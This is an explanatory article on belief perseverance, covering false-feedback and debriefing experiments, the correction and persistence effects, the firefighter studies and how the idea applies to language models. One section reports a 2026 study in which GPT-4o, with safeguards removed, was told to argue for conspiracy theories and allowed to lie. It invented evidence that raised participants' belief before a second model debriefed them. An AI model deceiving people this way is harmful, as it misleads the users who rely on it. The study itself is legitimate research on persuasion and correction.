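# Belief perseverance after evidence is discredited

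## What it means for a belief to outlast its evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief, wholly or in part, after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. In the best-known demonstration, a student reads a set of suicide notes, some real and some made up, and tries to pick out the real ones. The experimenter tells her that she did very well, but later explains that the score was fixed before she started and had nothing to do with her answers. She accepts this, yet when the experimenter asks how good she is at the task, she still rates herself highly. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes this experiment. Psychologists have since looked for the same pattern in people who read retracted news reports and political fact-checks, and computer scientists have begun to look for something like it in language models.

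To discredit a piece of evidence is to show that it has no bearing on the question, for example because somebody invented it. In the laboratory this usually happens through a debriefing, in which researchers who have deceived their participants tell them that the information was false. Debriefing normally ends an experiment, but in perseverance research it comes before the main measurement. A process debriefing also explains how discredited information can continue to influence judgment. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) ended their sessions with a process debriefing, a sensible precaution given that their participants had just kept their beliefs after an ordinary one.

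The term is also used loosely for anyone who clings to a view against contrary evidence, such as a member of a doomsday cult after the appointed day has passed. The narrower sense concerns the grounds of the belief. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, quote a standard reference definition on which the new information "contradicts or disconfirms the basis of that belief". The cult member has learned that a prediction was false, whereas the student, who may still be gifted, has learned only that she never had a reason to think so.

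A related term, the continued influence effect, refers to the use of a retracted statement in later reasoning, even by people who remember the retraction. Siebert and Siebert separate the two effects by how researchers test for them. In a perseverance experiment, participants receive information on a topic, learn that it was false, and then give their opinion on the topic. In the classic continued-influence experiment, they read a series of short reports about an unfolding event, such as a fire, and one of the reports is later withdrawn. They then answer open-ended questions about the event, and researchers count how often the answers draw on the withdrawn report. A person could show continued influence without perseverance by agreeing that the cause of the fire is unknown but still using the retracted cause to explain the thick smoke. More recent studies of continued influence often ask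 for ratings and omit the unfolding story, which makes the two kinds of experiment harder to tell apart.

### Losing a reason and gaining a contrary one

New information can count against a belief in two ways, which McGrath (2021) illustrates in *Undercutting Defeat* with one news story. A reader comes to believe, from a Buzzfeed report, that a public official induced someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers independently report that the official did no such thing, the reader has rebutting evidence, which is evidence that the belief is false. Suppose the reader learns instead that Buzzfeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter. This is undercutting evidence, which removes the support for the belief without supporting its opposite, so the official may still be guilty.

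The philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction and made it precise in *Justification and Defeat* (1994). If P is a reason for believing Q, a rebutting consideration is a reason for denying Q, while an undercutting consideration is a reason for doubting that P would be true only if Q were. In Pollock's example, an object looks red (P), which is ordinarily a good reason to think that it is red (Q). Someone then learns that red lamps are shining on it, and that such lamps can make things look red when they are not. The object's appearance is no longer a guide to its colour, but the lamps are no reason to think it is some other colour. The fact that the score in the suicide-note experiment was fixed is also an undercutting consideration, because the experimenter would have announced the same result whatever the student answered.

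Outright fabrication differs slightly from Pollock's undercutting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* treats separately cases in which one of the believer's reasons turns out to be false. A man thinks that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife has passed on an expert's opinion, and then he discovers that the opinion came from someone who knows little about computers. An expert's opinion would still be a good reason to suspect a fault, but he never had an expert's opinion. An invented case study fails as evidence in the same way. Epistemologists have grounds for the distinction, but it makes little difference to the experiments, because in both cases the belief loses its support without any evidence against it being added. "Undercutting evidence", taken broadly, covers both.

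McGrath adds that a single piece of information can both rebut and undercut a belief. Many real corrections do both. Suppose a newspaper withdraws its statement that a fire began in the storeroom. This undercuts the belief that the fire started there, and adding that it began in the kitchen also rebuts that belief. If belief falls more after the fuller correction, the claim about the kitchen could be the cause, so we could learn little from the larger fall about how people handle the loss of a reason.

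### The correction effect, the persistence effect and the backfire effect

Suppose that people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that some food additive causes headaches. Those who have seen no evidence average 50. Those who have read a fake study average 80, and those who have read the study and then learned it was fake average 60. The 50 is the never-exposed baseline, which is the belief of comparable people who never saw the discredited evidence. For a language model, the baseline is the answer of a comparable model that never saw it. Three comparisons are possible, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

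| Quantity | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | How far belief falls when the evidence is discredited or the claim corrected | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Persistence effect | How far belief after the correction still differs from the never-exposed baseline | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Backfire effect | How far belief after the correction exceeds what it would have been with no correction | None; it would need a figure above 80 |

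The correction effect and the persistence effect add up to the false study's total influence (20 + 10 = 30), a third of which has survived. Calculating one effect from the other therefore requires knowing the total, and both effects can be large at once. If the invented study had raised belief to 95 and the discrediting had lowered it to 70, the correction effect would be 25 and the persistence effect 20. A correction can therefore work even though the false belief persists in the same people. Belief can also fall below the baseline, to 45 for instance, which means people have overcorrected.

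A recent dispute shows what happens when researchers combine the quantities. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the null result came from combining two distinct kinds of effect. Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, where their account of the method makes this objection easy to check.

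They computed a correction effect by comparing people who received only the misinformation with people who also received a correction, or by comparing the same people before and after the correction. They computed a persistence effect by comparing corrected people with a control group, or with their own ratings from before the misinformation. Then they reversed the sign of the persistence effect and pooled it with the correction effect. In the updated data that Chan and Albarracin report, the correction effect is 0.39 standard deviations and the persistence effect is 0.34. The pooled figure is 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so it does not differ reliably from zero.

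On the invented scale, a correction that lowered belief from 80 to 65 would have a correction effect of 15 and a persistence effect of 15. The pooled score would be zero, even though the correction had removed half of the false study's influence. If belief fell only to 70, the pooled score would be negative. Chan and Albarracin describe a negative score as "backfiring", but in that case belief has still dropped by ten points, and nobody believes the claim more than they would have without the correction. Of the 52 papers citing the meta-analysis, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that took it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for false claims about science, while Chan and Albarracin counted six.

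They pooled the two effects because only 28% of the experiments they reviewed supplied both; 45% supplied only the correction effect and 27% only the persistence effect. A combined score let them use every experiment to study which circumstances make corrections do better or worse, which was their registered aim. But readers need the separate effects to tell whether corrections lower belief (0.39) and whether any of it remains afterward (0.34).

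Their other reason is possible publication bias, which is more troubling for the field as a whole. Published studies of correction and of persistence both reported too few weak effects. Chan and Albarracin suggest that researchers who study corrections may not publish experiments in which the correction fails, while researchers who study perseverance may not publish those in which people let go of the belief. If so, both literatures overstate their own effects.

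### Why total discrediting is the cleaner test

Most disputes about stubbornness concern ordinary counterevidence. Suppose someone who thinks that capital punishment deters murder reads a study that found no deterrence, and lowers her confidence from 80 to 75 percent. Whether that change is too small depends on the quality of the study, what else she has read, and how much she trusts the people who wrote it. Anderson and colleagues concede that in such cases an observer can usually say only that some change is warranted, not how much.

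Total discrediting removes most of this difficulty. If all the evidence that moved a person's belief from 50 to 80 was fictitious, most people would agree that the belief should return to 50, though philosophers have proposed exceptions. Nobody needs to weigh the quality of a rival study to reach that answer. This holds only if the discrediting covers all the evidence the person received and the person believes it. Someone who suspects that the debriefing is another trick has reason to keep some of the belief. The discrediting must also be purely undercutting, which means it adds no new evidence against the belief. If the experimenter added that the student had in fact done badly, her belief should fall below its starting point, by an amount that is again open to argument.

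To tell whether a belief has outlasted its evidence, a researcher needs to know what people would believe without that evidence. This baseline need not be zero or the middle of the scale. Anderson and colleagues gave students two invented case files, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, arranged to suggest either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. After the debriefing, the students estimated how much more often good firefighters than bad ones would choose the risky option on new test questions. Ten students who had seen no files put the difference at 19.4 percentage points. Students whose files favoured risk put it at 31.7, about 12 points above the baseline, and students whose files favoured caution put it at −5.5, about 25 points below. Ten people make a rough baseline, but without them the estimate of −5.5 would have looked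 like a belief that had almost disappeared, even though it was the larger of the two persistence effects.

Some ways of getting a reference point need fewer participants. Siebert and Siebert asked people for their opinions before showing them any misinformation, and used each person's first answer as the baseline. This also accounts for differences between people. But participants may remember their first answer and return to it to be consistent, which would make persistence look smaller than it is.

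Another method is to mislead half of the participants in one direction and half in the other, and then debrief everyone. If the debriefing removes the whole effect of the false evidence, the two halves should agree. Suppose a second group in the additive example reads an invented study that clears the additive, falls to 20, and climbs back to 40 after the debriefing. The gap between the groups is then 60 − 40 = 20, which is the sum of two persistence effects of 10. The gap would also be 20 if one group had recovered fully and the other had stayed 20 points from where it started, so this design can show that an effect persisted but not in which group.

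### What a language model's answer can rest on

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including answers to questions. Its "belief" here means the answer it gives or the probability it assigns to one. The measurements don't depend on whether it believes anything the way a person does. The grounds for an answer can be in the current conversation, such as a document the user pasted in; in saved notes, which some systems write during one session and load into later ones; or in the weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that hold whatever the model retains from its training text.

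How hard it is to get a never-exposed baseline depends on where the model's evidence is. If the evidence is in the conversation, a researcher can ask the same model the same question in a fresh conversation without the document, a comparison no psychologist can make for a single person. Saved notes allow the same comparison if the researcher can delete them, although a note may have kept a conclusion without its source. A claim absorbed in training is the hardest case, because the proper comparison requires training another model in the same way on text that lacks the claim.

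The stated grounds for an answer, meaning the reasons a person or model gives for it, may not be what produced it. A model may cite a pasted report for an answer that it would have given anyway from its weights. If the user then shows that the report was forged and the answer stays the same, the persistence effect is zero, because the never-exposed baseline, the answer the model gives without seeing the report, is the same. Someone who saw only the conversation could easily mistake this for perseverance, because the model kept its conclusion after losing its only stated reason. People can also misreport why they believe something, but with a model the researcher can remove the report, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

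## False-feedback experiments: do debriefed people return to where they started?

Research on debriefing began with an ethical question. In 1963 Stanley Milgram published an experiment in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, and critics accused him of harming the participants. Milgram answered that he had debriefed everyone afterwards. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, traces psychology's first published use of the word "debriefing" to that answer. Deception was common by then, appearing in 43.9% of the studies in the 1963 *Journal of Personality*, up from 23.8% in 1948. Most researchers assumed that explaining a deception would undo its effects, but hardly anyone had tested this.

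Elaine Walster and colleagues tested whether debriefing works in *Effectiveness of Debriefing Following Deception Experiments* (1967). They wrote that most experimenters seemed convinced that a thorough debriefing would return a participant "to his preexperimental state", but their own results gave little support to this. Later reviewers disagree about how much the debriefing corrected. Miketta lists the study among those in which debriefing had no appreciable effect, which would mean a correction effect near zero. Greenspan and Loftus's *What happens after debriefing?* (2021) lists it among those in which debriefing failed to correct completely, which would mean only that the persistence effect was above zero. Belief perseverance requires only that the correction be incomplete.

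### Twenty-five pairs of suicide notes

In the suicide-note experiments of 1975, each participant judged 25 pairs of notes, with one real note in each pair, and then received a score that had been fixed in advance. Some participants were told that they had picked correctly 24 times out of 25, some that they had managed only 10, and others that they had done about as well as the average student. The task suited the experiments because it was new to everyone, so the score was almost the only evidence participants had of how well they could spot a genuine suicide note.

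Next, the experimenter debriefed some of the participants. In the standard version, which the researchers called an outcome debriefing, the experimenter explained only that chance had determined the score. Some participants received a process debriefing instead. Participants then rated their own performance and ability.

After the outcome debriefing, participants who had been told they did badly still rated their social perceptiveness lower than participants who had been told they did well. The scores had been assigned at random, so real ability should have been about equal in the two groups.

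Because both groups were misled, we cannot tell from the gap between them how much each contributed to it. The students with average scores are a partial reference point, but their score was also invented, so they are not a never-exposed baseline like the one Anderson and colleagues later obtained in the firefighter study. The samples were also narrow, consisting of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates in the two experiments, and the researchers divided them among several combinations of score and debriefing.

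In the second experiment, observers watched the session and overheard both the false score and the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found substantial perseverance in these observers as well as in the participants. This makes some explanations less likely. A participant might reasonably treat having felt sure about many of the notes as evidence of her ability, whatever the experimenter said about the score, but an observer had no such feeling to go on. The observers' own pride wasn't at stake either, although they may still have been pleased or embarrassed on the participant's behalf.

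The process debriefing worked much better and generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves. This is encouraging for researchers who run such experiments, but hard to interpret. A participant who has just heard that people often go on believing discredited scores also knows which answer the experimenter would regard as a mistake, so she may have changed what she wrote on the form without changing her mind about her ability. Participants gave their ratings directly after the explanation, so the ratings don't show whether their beliefs changed.

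### Was the score false, or the test?

A student who chose a note from each of 25 pairs, and then hears that her score was invented, still doesn't know her real score. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler examined this problem in *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm* (2007). They suspected that participants try to guess their real score and start from the false one because it is the only number they have. Someone who had been told "24" might adjust down to 20, and someone who had been told "10" might adjust up to 14. Their guesses would still differ by six even though both accepted the debriefing.

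The researchers therefore wrote a "revised outcome debriefing", which told participants that the score was false and that the test did not measure any underlying ability. Participants would then have no true score to guess at, so they should stop using the false one as a starting point. Miketta reports that the standard outcome debriefing failed, as it had in 1975, and that the process debriefing again did better. The revised version worked best and was the only one that stopped participants from brooding about their performance after the session.

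Given this finding, some of the perseverance in 1975 may have come from an incomplete debriefing. The experimenter discredited the score but did not challenge the idea that the test measured something and that the participant had a real result on it. A complete debriefing would have to discredit the test as well. But the revised debriefing also changes what the self-rating question means, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. If telling real notes from invented ones reflects no ability, it makes less sense to ask a participant how good she is at it, and a rating near the middle may mean only that she no longer thinks the question has an answer.

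McFarland and her colleagues also thought that their version demanded less of people, who only had to learn that the test was worthless. A process debriefing takes effort and some willingness, because it asks participants to notice a bias in their own thinking and correct for it.

Their study repeated the 1975 procedure closely enough to count as a replication of its main result, but it predates preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a method and analysis before collecting data. No preregistered direct replication of the 1975 experiments appears to have been published.

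### When the false feedback hurts

Stefanie Miketta and Malte Friese tested whether the revised debriefing would still work when the false feedback concerned traits such as intelligence or looks, which people care about more than their skill at judging suicide notes. They ran five experiments at a German university.

In the opening experiment, students had four minutes to solve 12 word puzzles, each of which asked for one word that connected three others. Half the students believed they were taking an intelligence test that predicted academic success. Their puzzles were so hard that people in a pilot study had solved only 6% of them. The experimenter marked their answers with a red pen and expressed surprise at how few were right. These students, who averaged 1.25 correct answers, then read a fake journal article that gave the average score as 7.2. The other students believed they were trying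 out puzzles for a pilot study. They received easy puzzles, solved about nine, and were not evaluated.

Half of each group then read a debriefing before rating themselves, and the other half read it afterwards. It explained that the test was not a real intelligence test, that it did not predict academic success, that the average in the article was false, and that chance had determined who received hard puzzles. Everyone ticked a box to confirm that they understood. Miketta reports these averages, on which higher numbers are better:

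| Measure | "Failed", not yet debriefed | No feedback, not yet debriefed | "Failed", debriefed | No feedback, debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem about performance | 3.16 | 3.54 | 3.19 | 3.60 |
| Mood (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Own abilities compared with the average student (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.72 | 4.17 | 4.78 |

Students who were falsely told they had failed rated their own intelligence and competence 0.56 points lower than the others did before the debriefing and 0.61 points lower after it, so the debriefing barely changed the gap.

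Only the ratings of ability bear directly on belief perseverance. Self-esteem mixes belief with feeling, and mood is not a conclusion drawn from evidence. A student can fully accept that a test was rigged and still feel flat a minute after a stranger shook his head over her answers. The two groups' experiences also really differed, since one got stuck on nearly every puzzle and the other solved most of them. As Miketta describes the debriefing, students learned that the average they had been given was false but not what the true one was, so they could still wonder how they had done. The pilot results would have shown them that 1.25 was better than the usual score on those puzzles.

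A smaller problem is that the exclusions may have skewed the sample. Miketta and Friese recruited 100 students and excluded 11 who admitted not looking at the false average. Only the "failed" groups received the article, so all 11 must have come from those groups. The students who remained in them had taken the trouble to look up how they compared with others, and may have minded the answer more than most.

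In later experiments in the series, students recorded a video introducing themselves for a supposed study of online dating, and two fictitious viewers then rated them as not especially likeable or attractive. The researchers also tried stronger remedies. Some students heard the debriefing in person from a trained experimenter, and others read it and then wrote an essay meant to restore their self-regard.

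The last experiment, with 123 students, used the word puzzles again to compare all of these remedies. None produced a statistically significant improvement over no debriefing, and Miketta concludes that none was effective. Self-esteem about performance averaged 3.44 among undebriefed students who had "failed" and 3.93 among those who had not, so the feedback had lowered it by about half a point. Students who had read the written debriefing, however, averaged 3.83, a recovery of about four-fifths of the loss. With roughly 25 students in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large recovery from none. The ratings of ability could not be used to test the remedies, because this time the false feedback had not reliably lowered them.

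Pooling four of the experiments gives a steadier estimate of the false feedback's effect, which was to lower scores across mood, self-esteem and self-perception by 0.65 standard deviations. Debriefed students still scored 0.55 standard deviations below students who had received positive feedback or none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.83. This is close to a persistence effect, although the comparison group included students who had just been praised, which sets a high baseline. The correction effect, measured against students who had received the negative feedback and no debriefing, was 0.22, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.42. (The 0.55 and 0.22 do not add up to 0.65 because Miketta estimated each from a separate comparison.) Greenspan and Loftus cite this work among the revised debriefings that tend to be more effective against false feedback, but that somewhat overstates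 a gain of 0.22.

Miketta and Friese also contacted students again after they had gone home, almost two days later on average in the final experiment. Although everyone had received a debriefing by then, those who had received the bad news liked the study and the experimenter less, and said that the study had affected them more negatively, by a full standard deviation in the pooled data. This result is important for an ethics committee, but it is weak evidence of belief perseverance. People whom a researcher has misled and upset have good reason to think less of the researcher, and the debriefing gives them that reason by revealing the deception.

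### A stolen wallet and a balloon ride

Rachel Greenspan and Elizabeth Loftus looked for lasting effects on memory, using leading questions to introduce false details into people's recollection of an event. The 373 undergraduates in their study watched a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a grey jacket shouts at the man. Some then answered questions that mentioned "the woman in the red jacket" or implied that the thief had taken a camera. A control group answered neutral questions, which provided a baseline from people never exposed to the false details.

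Participants who had read the leading questions were more likely than the control group to remember a red jacket and a stolen camera. A research assistant then told them that the study had contained misinformation and explained why the deception was necessary. About five days later, everyone took the memory test again. The difference between the groups had shrunk but remained for both details. Among misled participants, 75% of those who had chosen the red jacket on the first test chose it again, and 63% of those who had chosen the camera did the same.

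That study had no group that was misled and left undebriefed, so the shrinkage could have come from the debriefing or from the passing of several days. The second study, with 439 participants and a gap of about eight days, included such a group. It also added an enhanced debriefing, which explained in more detail how memory errors arise and assured participants that they are normal. It named the camera as misinformation but did not mention the jacket. The table gives the percentage of misled participants who repeated their error at the second test.

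| False detail chosen at the first test | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (named only in the enhanced version) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

After the enhanced debriefing, misled participants no longer differed detectably from the control group on the camera. The debriefing had almost no effect on the jacket, even though the same people had read the same explanation of how memory goes wrong. Participants needed to know which detail was false, and general advice about memory was not enough. The 18% figure comes from fewer than thirty people, but the difference between the camera and the jacket is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

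Greenspan and Loftus modeled their typical debriefing on the ones researchers ordinarily use, telling participants that some of the information had been false but not which details. A participant who remembered a red jacket could not know that it was one of the planted details, so she had not lost her evidence as the suicide-note students had. The 78% should therefore not be treated as a measure of stubbornness. Naming the camera as misinformation solved this problem, but participants then also learned that the thief had not stolen a camera, which is rebutting evidence. Neither debriefing tests what happens when people lose a particular reason for a belief and learn nothing else.

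Debriefed people can also stop believing in an event that they still seem to remember. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment by Henry Otgaar and colleagues (2013) in which interviewers led people to think that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed a false memory gave it up. Another 38% no longer believed in the ride but kept some memory of it, and only one person still both believed in it and remembered it. One participant accepted his father's word that the ride had never happened, but reported that he still had images of the balloon. A researcher who asked him only what he could picture would have recorded the debriefing as a failure, even though he no longer believed in the ride.

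Children may find it harder to let go of false memories. In an earlier study by Otgaar and colleagues (2009), also described by Greenspan and Loftus, nearly 40% of primary-school children still strongly endorsed a false memory after debriefing, either of choking on a sweet or of being abducted by a UFO.

### A debriefing that also rebutted the claim

In January 2026 a much larger set of experiments produced the opposite result. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and had allowed it to lie. The first experiment had 1,092 participants across the two conditions and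 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all of its safeguards removed.

Among participants whose model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. The researchers then told them they had been deceived and had them talk to a second copy of the model, which rebutted the false claims from the first conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. A second experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar results. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the debriefing, and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

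On average, these people seem to have ended up believing less than they did at the start, with nothing like the perseverance seen in 1975. But the debriefing did more than tell them they had been misled. One participant's rating of the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour began at 49 and rose to 99 after the first conversation, in which the model invented evidence for it. In the debriefing the model explained, among other things, that the trails behind aircraft are ordinary condensation trails, and the rating dropped to 10. That explanation would be a reason to reject the theory even for somebody who had never heard the invented evidence.

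One would therefore expect sensible people to fall below their starting point. Such a fall doesn't show that they overcorrected or that the discredited evidence had lost all its influence. If the false claims still pushed belief up by 5 points after the debriefing while the new counterarguments pushed it down by 11, the average would finish 6 points below the start, very close to the real figure, despite a persistence effect of 5 points.

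In the other half of the experiment, the model argued against the theory from the outset, and belief fell by 12.1 points. If the debriefing had cancelled the first conversation and then persuaded people equally well, they should have ended about 12 points below their starting level, but they ended about 6 below it. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where direct argument lowered belief by 12.9 points and people ended 3.2 points below their starting level after the debriefing. Some of the model's original influence may therefore have survived. The comparison is far from exact, though, because the opposing conversations addressed the whole theory, whereas the debriefing answered particular false claims.

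Those claims were also only part of the model's output. Costello and colleagues used another AI system to fact-check the conversations. It rated 26.5% of the statements made in favour of the theories as clearly false, and the rest as anywhere from doubtful to accurate. A participant who came across a true and relevant fact in the first conversation had a good reason to keep some of the belief it supported, so even a perfectly rational person would not necessarily have returned all the way to their original view.

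The researchers used each person's opening rating as the baseline. They did not include a group that had no conversation about the theory, because in earlier experiments of the same kind, people who talked to a model about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. That is reasonable for measuring persuasion, but the most important comparison for measuring persistence is with people who received the rebuttals without first hearing the false case. If their final ratings were lower than those of the debriefed people, the difference would be the persistence effect. Another group could be told only that the model had been instructed to persuade them and allowed to lie, with no rebuttal. That would be much closer to what the experimenter told the students in 1975.

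## Experiments on why discredited evidence keeps its influence

Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, two of the psychologists behind the 1975 experiments, thought that people who learn something striking tend to work out why it would be true, and that this explanation may sustain the belief after the original fact is discredited. They tested this in 1980 with Craig Anderson, using the two invented firefighters. They chose a subject in which students had little at stake and deliberately provided little evidence. If a belief based on two case files could survive students learning that the files were fictional, then neither pride nor a large amount of earlier evidence could fully explain why such beliefs persist.

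### Two firefighters and a page of explanation

In the first experiment, sixty of the seventy Stanford students who took part read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. Each firefighter's file contained some background, such as age and hobbies, and supposed answers to five dilemmas, each offering a risky option and a cautious one. For half of these students, the successful firefighter preferred the risky options and the unsuccessful one preferred the cautious ones. For the other half, the preferences were reversed. The students had to find the relationship between risk-taking and success and explain it in one page.

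The researchers then gave forty of the sixty a written debriefing. They explained that they had assigned the students at random to explain a positive or a negative relationship, had made up information to fit, and did not know the true relationship. They also asked these students to ignore the files and answer the remaining questions from their own beliefs. The other twenty went straight to the questions. Ten more students, in separate sessions, answered the same questions without learning anything about which firefighters had succeeded.

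This debriefing avoids a weakness of the suicide-note experiments, in which a student who learned that her score was false could still wonder what her real score was. Here the researchers had no real result to hide, but they discredited only half of the information. They told some students that the firefighters' success and failure were invented and their answers were genuine, and told others the reverse. Either version removes the link between risk and success, and students' beliefs did not differ consistently between the two.

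The researchers called their most direct measure perceived validity. Students estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful firefighters would make on the test, then the percentage that unsuccessful ones would make. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives a score from −100 to 100, and a positive score means the student believed that risk-takers make better firefighters.

| First experiment | Files favoured risk | Files favoured caution | Gap |
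|---|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |

The debriefing left about 57% of the gap in place. Students who had seen no files averaged 25.5. Those whose files favoured risk were still 10.5 points above that baseline, and those whose files favoured caution were 26.8 points below it, close to the figures for new test questions. The researchers did not assign the baseline students at random, so the gap between the two debriefed groups, with twenty students in each, is the more reliable result.

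Anderson and colleagues also asked students to predict the success of four new trainees and to guess how firefighters would answer five new dilemmas. They combined all three measures into a composite score, and the test statistics they report for it imply that about 66% of the gap remained after debriefing. They wrote that the students' theories "survived virtually intact", partly because the drop in the gap was not statistically significant. But a drop of about a third is not small, and with only ten students in each undebriefed group, the experiment had little chance of detecting it.

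The students seem to have believed the debriefing. When the researchers questioned them at the end, all of them could describe it accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it. They said that the relationship they had examined just seemed right, whatever the status of the files. One student whose files favoured risk warned that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although the researchers were convincing other students of that in the other half of the study.

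### Does writing an explanation make a belief last longer?

Every student with case files in the first experiment had written an explanation, so the experiment could not show whether writing one mattered. In the second experiment, 60 students read the files and were split into three equal groups. One group wrote an explanation and was then debriefed, one was debriefed without writing an explanation, and one did neither. Half of each group had files favouring risk and half had files favouring caution, making six cells of ten students. This time the debriefing stated that everything in the files was fictitious.

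The table gives the gap between students with opposite files, and the percentage of the undebriefed gap that remained.

| Second experiment | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after explaining | Debriefed without explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived validity | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| New dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |
| Four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

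The reported statistics imply that about 75% of the gap in composite scores remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with about 39% among those who had not. This difference was statistically significant for the composite score and for the new dilemmas and the new trainees taken separately. It was not significant for perceived validity, where the entire difference came from students whose files favoured caution. Students whose files favoured risk scored 39.0 with an explanation and 39.5 without.

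Students who wrote no explanation still differed reliably on the composite, so writing one was not necessary for perseverance. However, these students' remaining difference on the four new trainees was too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment had no group that wrote an explanation but was not debriefed, so the percentages compare only students who had explained the relationship with students who had not. If writing an explanation immediately strengthens the belief, the students who wrote one could have ended with a stronger belief even if the debriefing removed the same share from everyone. Anderson and colleagues interpreted the result as greater resistance to the debriefing, but a stronger belief before the debriefing would produce the same figures.

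Comparing the two experiments doesn't settle this. Among undebriefed students, the difference in perceived validity was 66.0 points for those who had written explanations in the first experiment and 111.4 for those who had written nothing in the second. Explaining a relationship probably doesn't weaken belief in it that much. More likely, groups of ten students vary a great deal, which is also a reason not to rely on the exact percentages in the table.

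### How an explanation could outlast its evidence

To explain these results, Anderson and colleagues proposed that a person who meets a surprising fact looks for its cause. Whatever explanation she finds will fit the fact, because she built it to fit. Once she has it, the explanation no longer depends on the fact. A student may reason that fires are dangerous and that a firefighter who hesitates will lose lives, and this reasoning is just as plausible after she learns that two case files were made up. The account also assumes that the debriefing does not prompt her to imagine the opposite case. If it did, she might notice that a reckless firefighter can get people killed too, and that she could have explained either result just as easily.

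They give the example of a scientist who has worked out why early humans would have settled in a certain region. The fossils that prompted the theory turn out to be worthless, but the reasons for settling there still seem good, so the scientist still thinks settlement was likely. Earlier work by Ross, Lepper and others supports one part of this. In 1977 they found that explaining a merely possible event in someone's life made people think it more likely, even though nobody had told them that it happened.

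In their written explanations, some students gave general reasons why risk-taking or caution would matter in a fire, while others only pointed out that the better firefighter in the files had chosen more of one kind of option. In the first experiment, students who gave general reasons kept more of their belief after the debriefing. This is consistent with the reasons sustaining the belief, because general reasons don't depend on the discredited files as a restatement of them does. In the second experiment, however, the correlation was weaker and not significant. The students also chose what to write, and those who already found the relationship plausible may have had more to say about its causes.

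In *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, Anderson, New and Speer (1985) used the firefighter files again and measured the reasons people had available after the debriefing. Students rated their beliefs and then wrote explanations of both possible relationships. The students came up with more arguments for the relationship their files had suggested, and those with more arguments for one side generally believed in it more strongly. Some perseverance remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for the arguments. Because the students wrote their arguments after rating their beliefs, some of the correlation could also be due to people writing more in favour of a view because they held it.

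Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied the source of the explanation. In *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting* (Davies, 1997), some people wrote their own explanations of an outcome, while others read one they were given. After learning that the outcome was false, those who had written their own kept more of their belief. The two groups did not differ in this way when nothing was discredited, so writing an explanation had not simply produced a stronger belief at the outset. This answers the objection about the missing group in the 1980 experiment, at least for this comparison.

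Davies then repeated the comparison with better ready-made explanations. People judged these to be better than the self-written ones, but the self-written ones still preserved more belief. This counts against the simplest version of the causal account, under which a better explanation should preserve more belief. Davies suggested that memory also matters, because people process an explanation more deeply and remember it better when they produce it themselves. In a third experiment, people who had written their own explanations also came up with fewer reasons for the opposite view. Having one set of reasons in mind may make it harder to think of another.

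### When the denial goes missing

In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Daniel Wegner, Gary Coulton and Richard Wenzlaff proposed a rival account that does not involve explanations. They suggested that people store a piece of information and its denial separately, and do not always retrieve both. For example, a student might hear that she did well on a test and later learn that this was false. When someone asks how she did, she may recall the success without the denial, even though she could repeat the debriefing correctly if asked about it.

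The two accounts lead to different predictions about people who are told that their score is meaningless before they receive it. On the causal account, the score should have little lasting effect, because they have nothing to explain. If the problem is that people store the score and its denial separately, a warning in advance should not help much. Wegner and his colleagues tested this by giving students false feedback and telling some of them beforehand that it would be false.

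The false feedback still shifted these students' estimates of how well they had performed. They never had reason to believe it, so the result is hard to explain by a causal story they built while they still trusted the score. But the feedback did not shift their ratings of their own ability. They seem to have absorbed the number without concluding that they were good or bad at the task.

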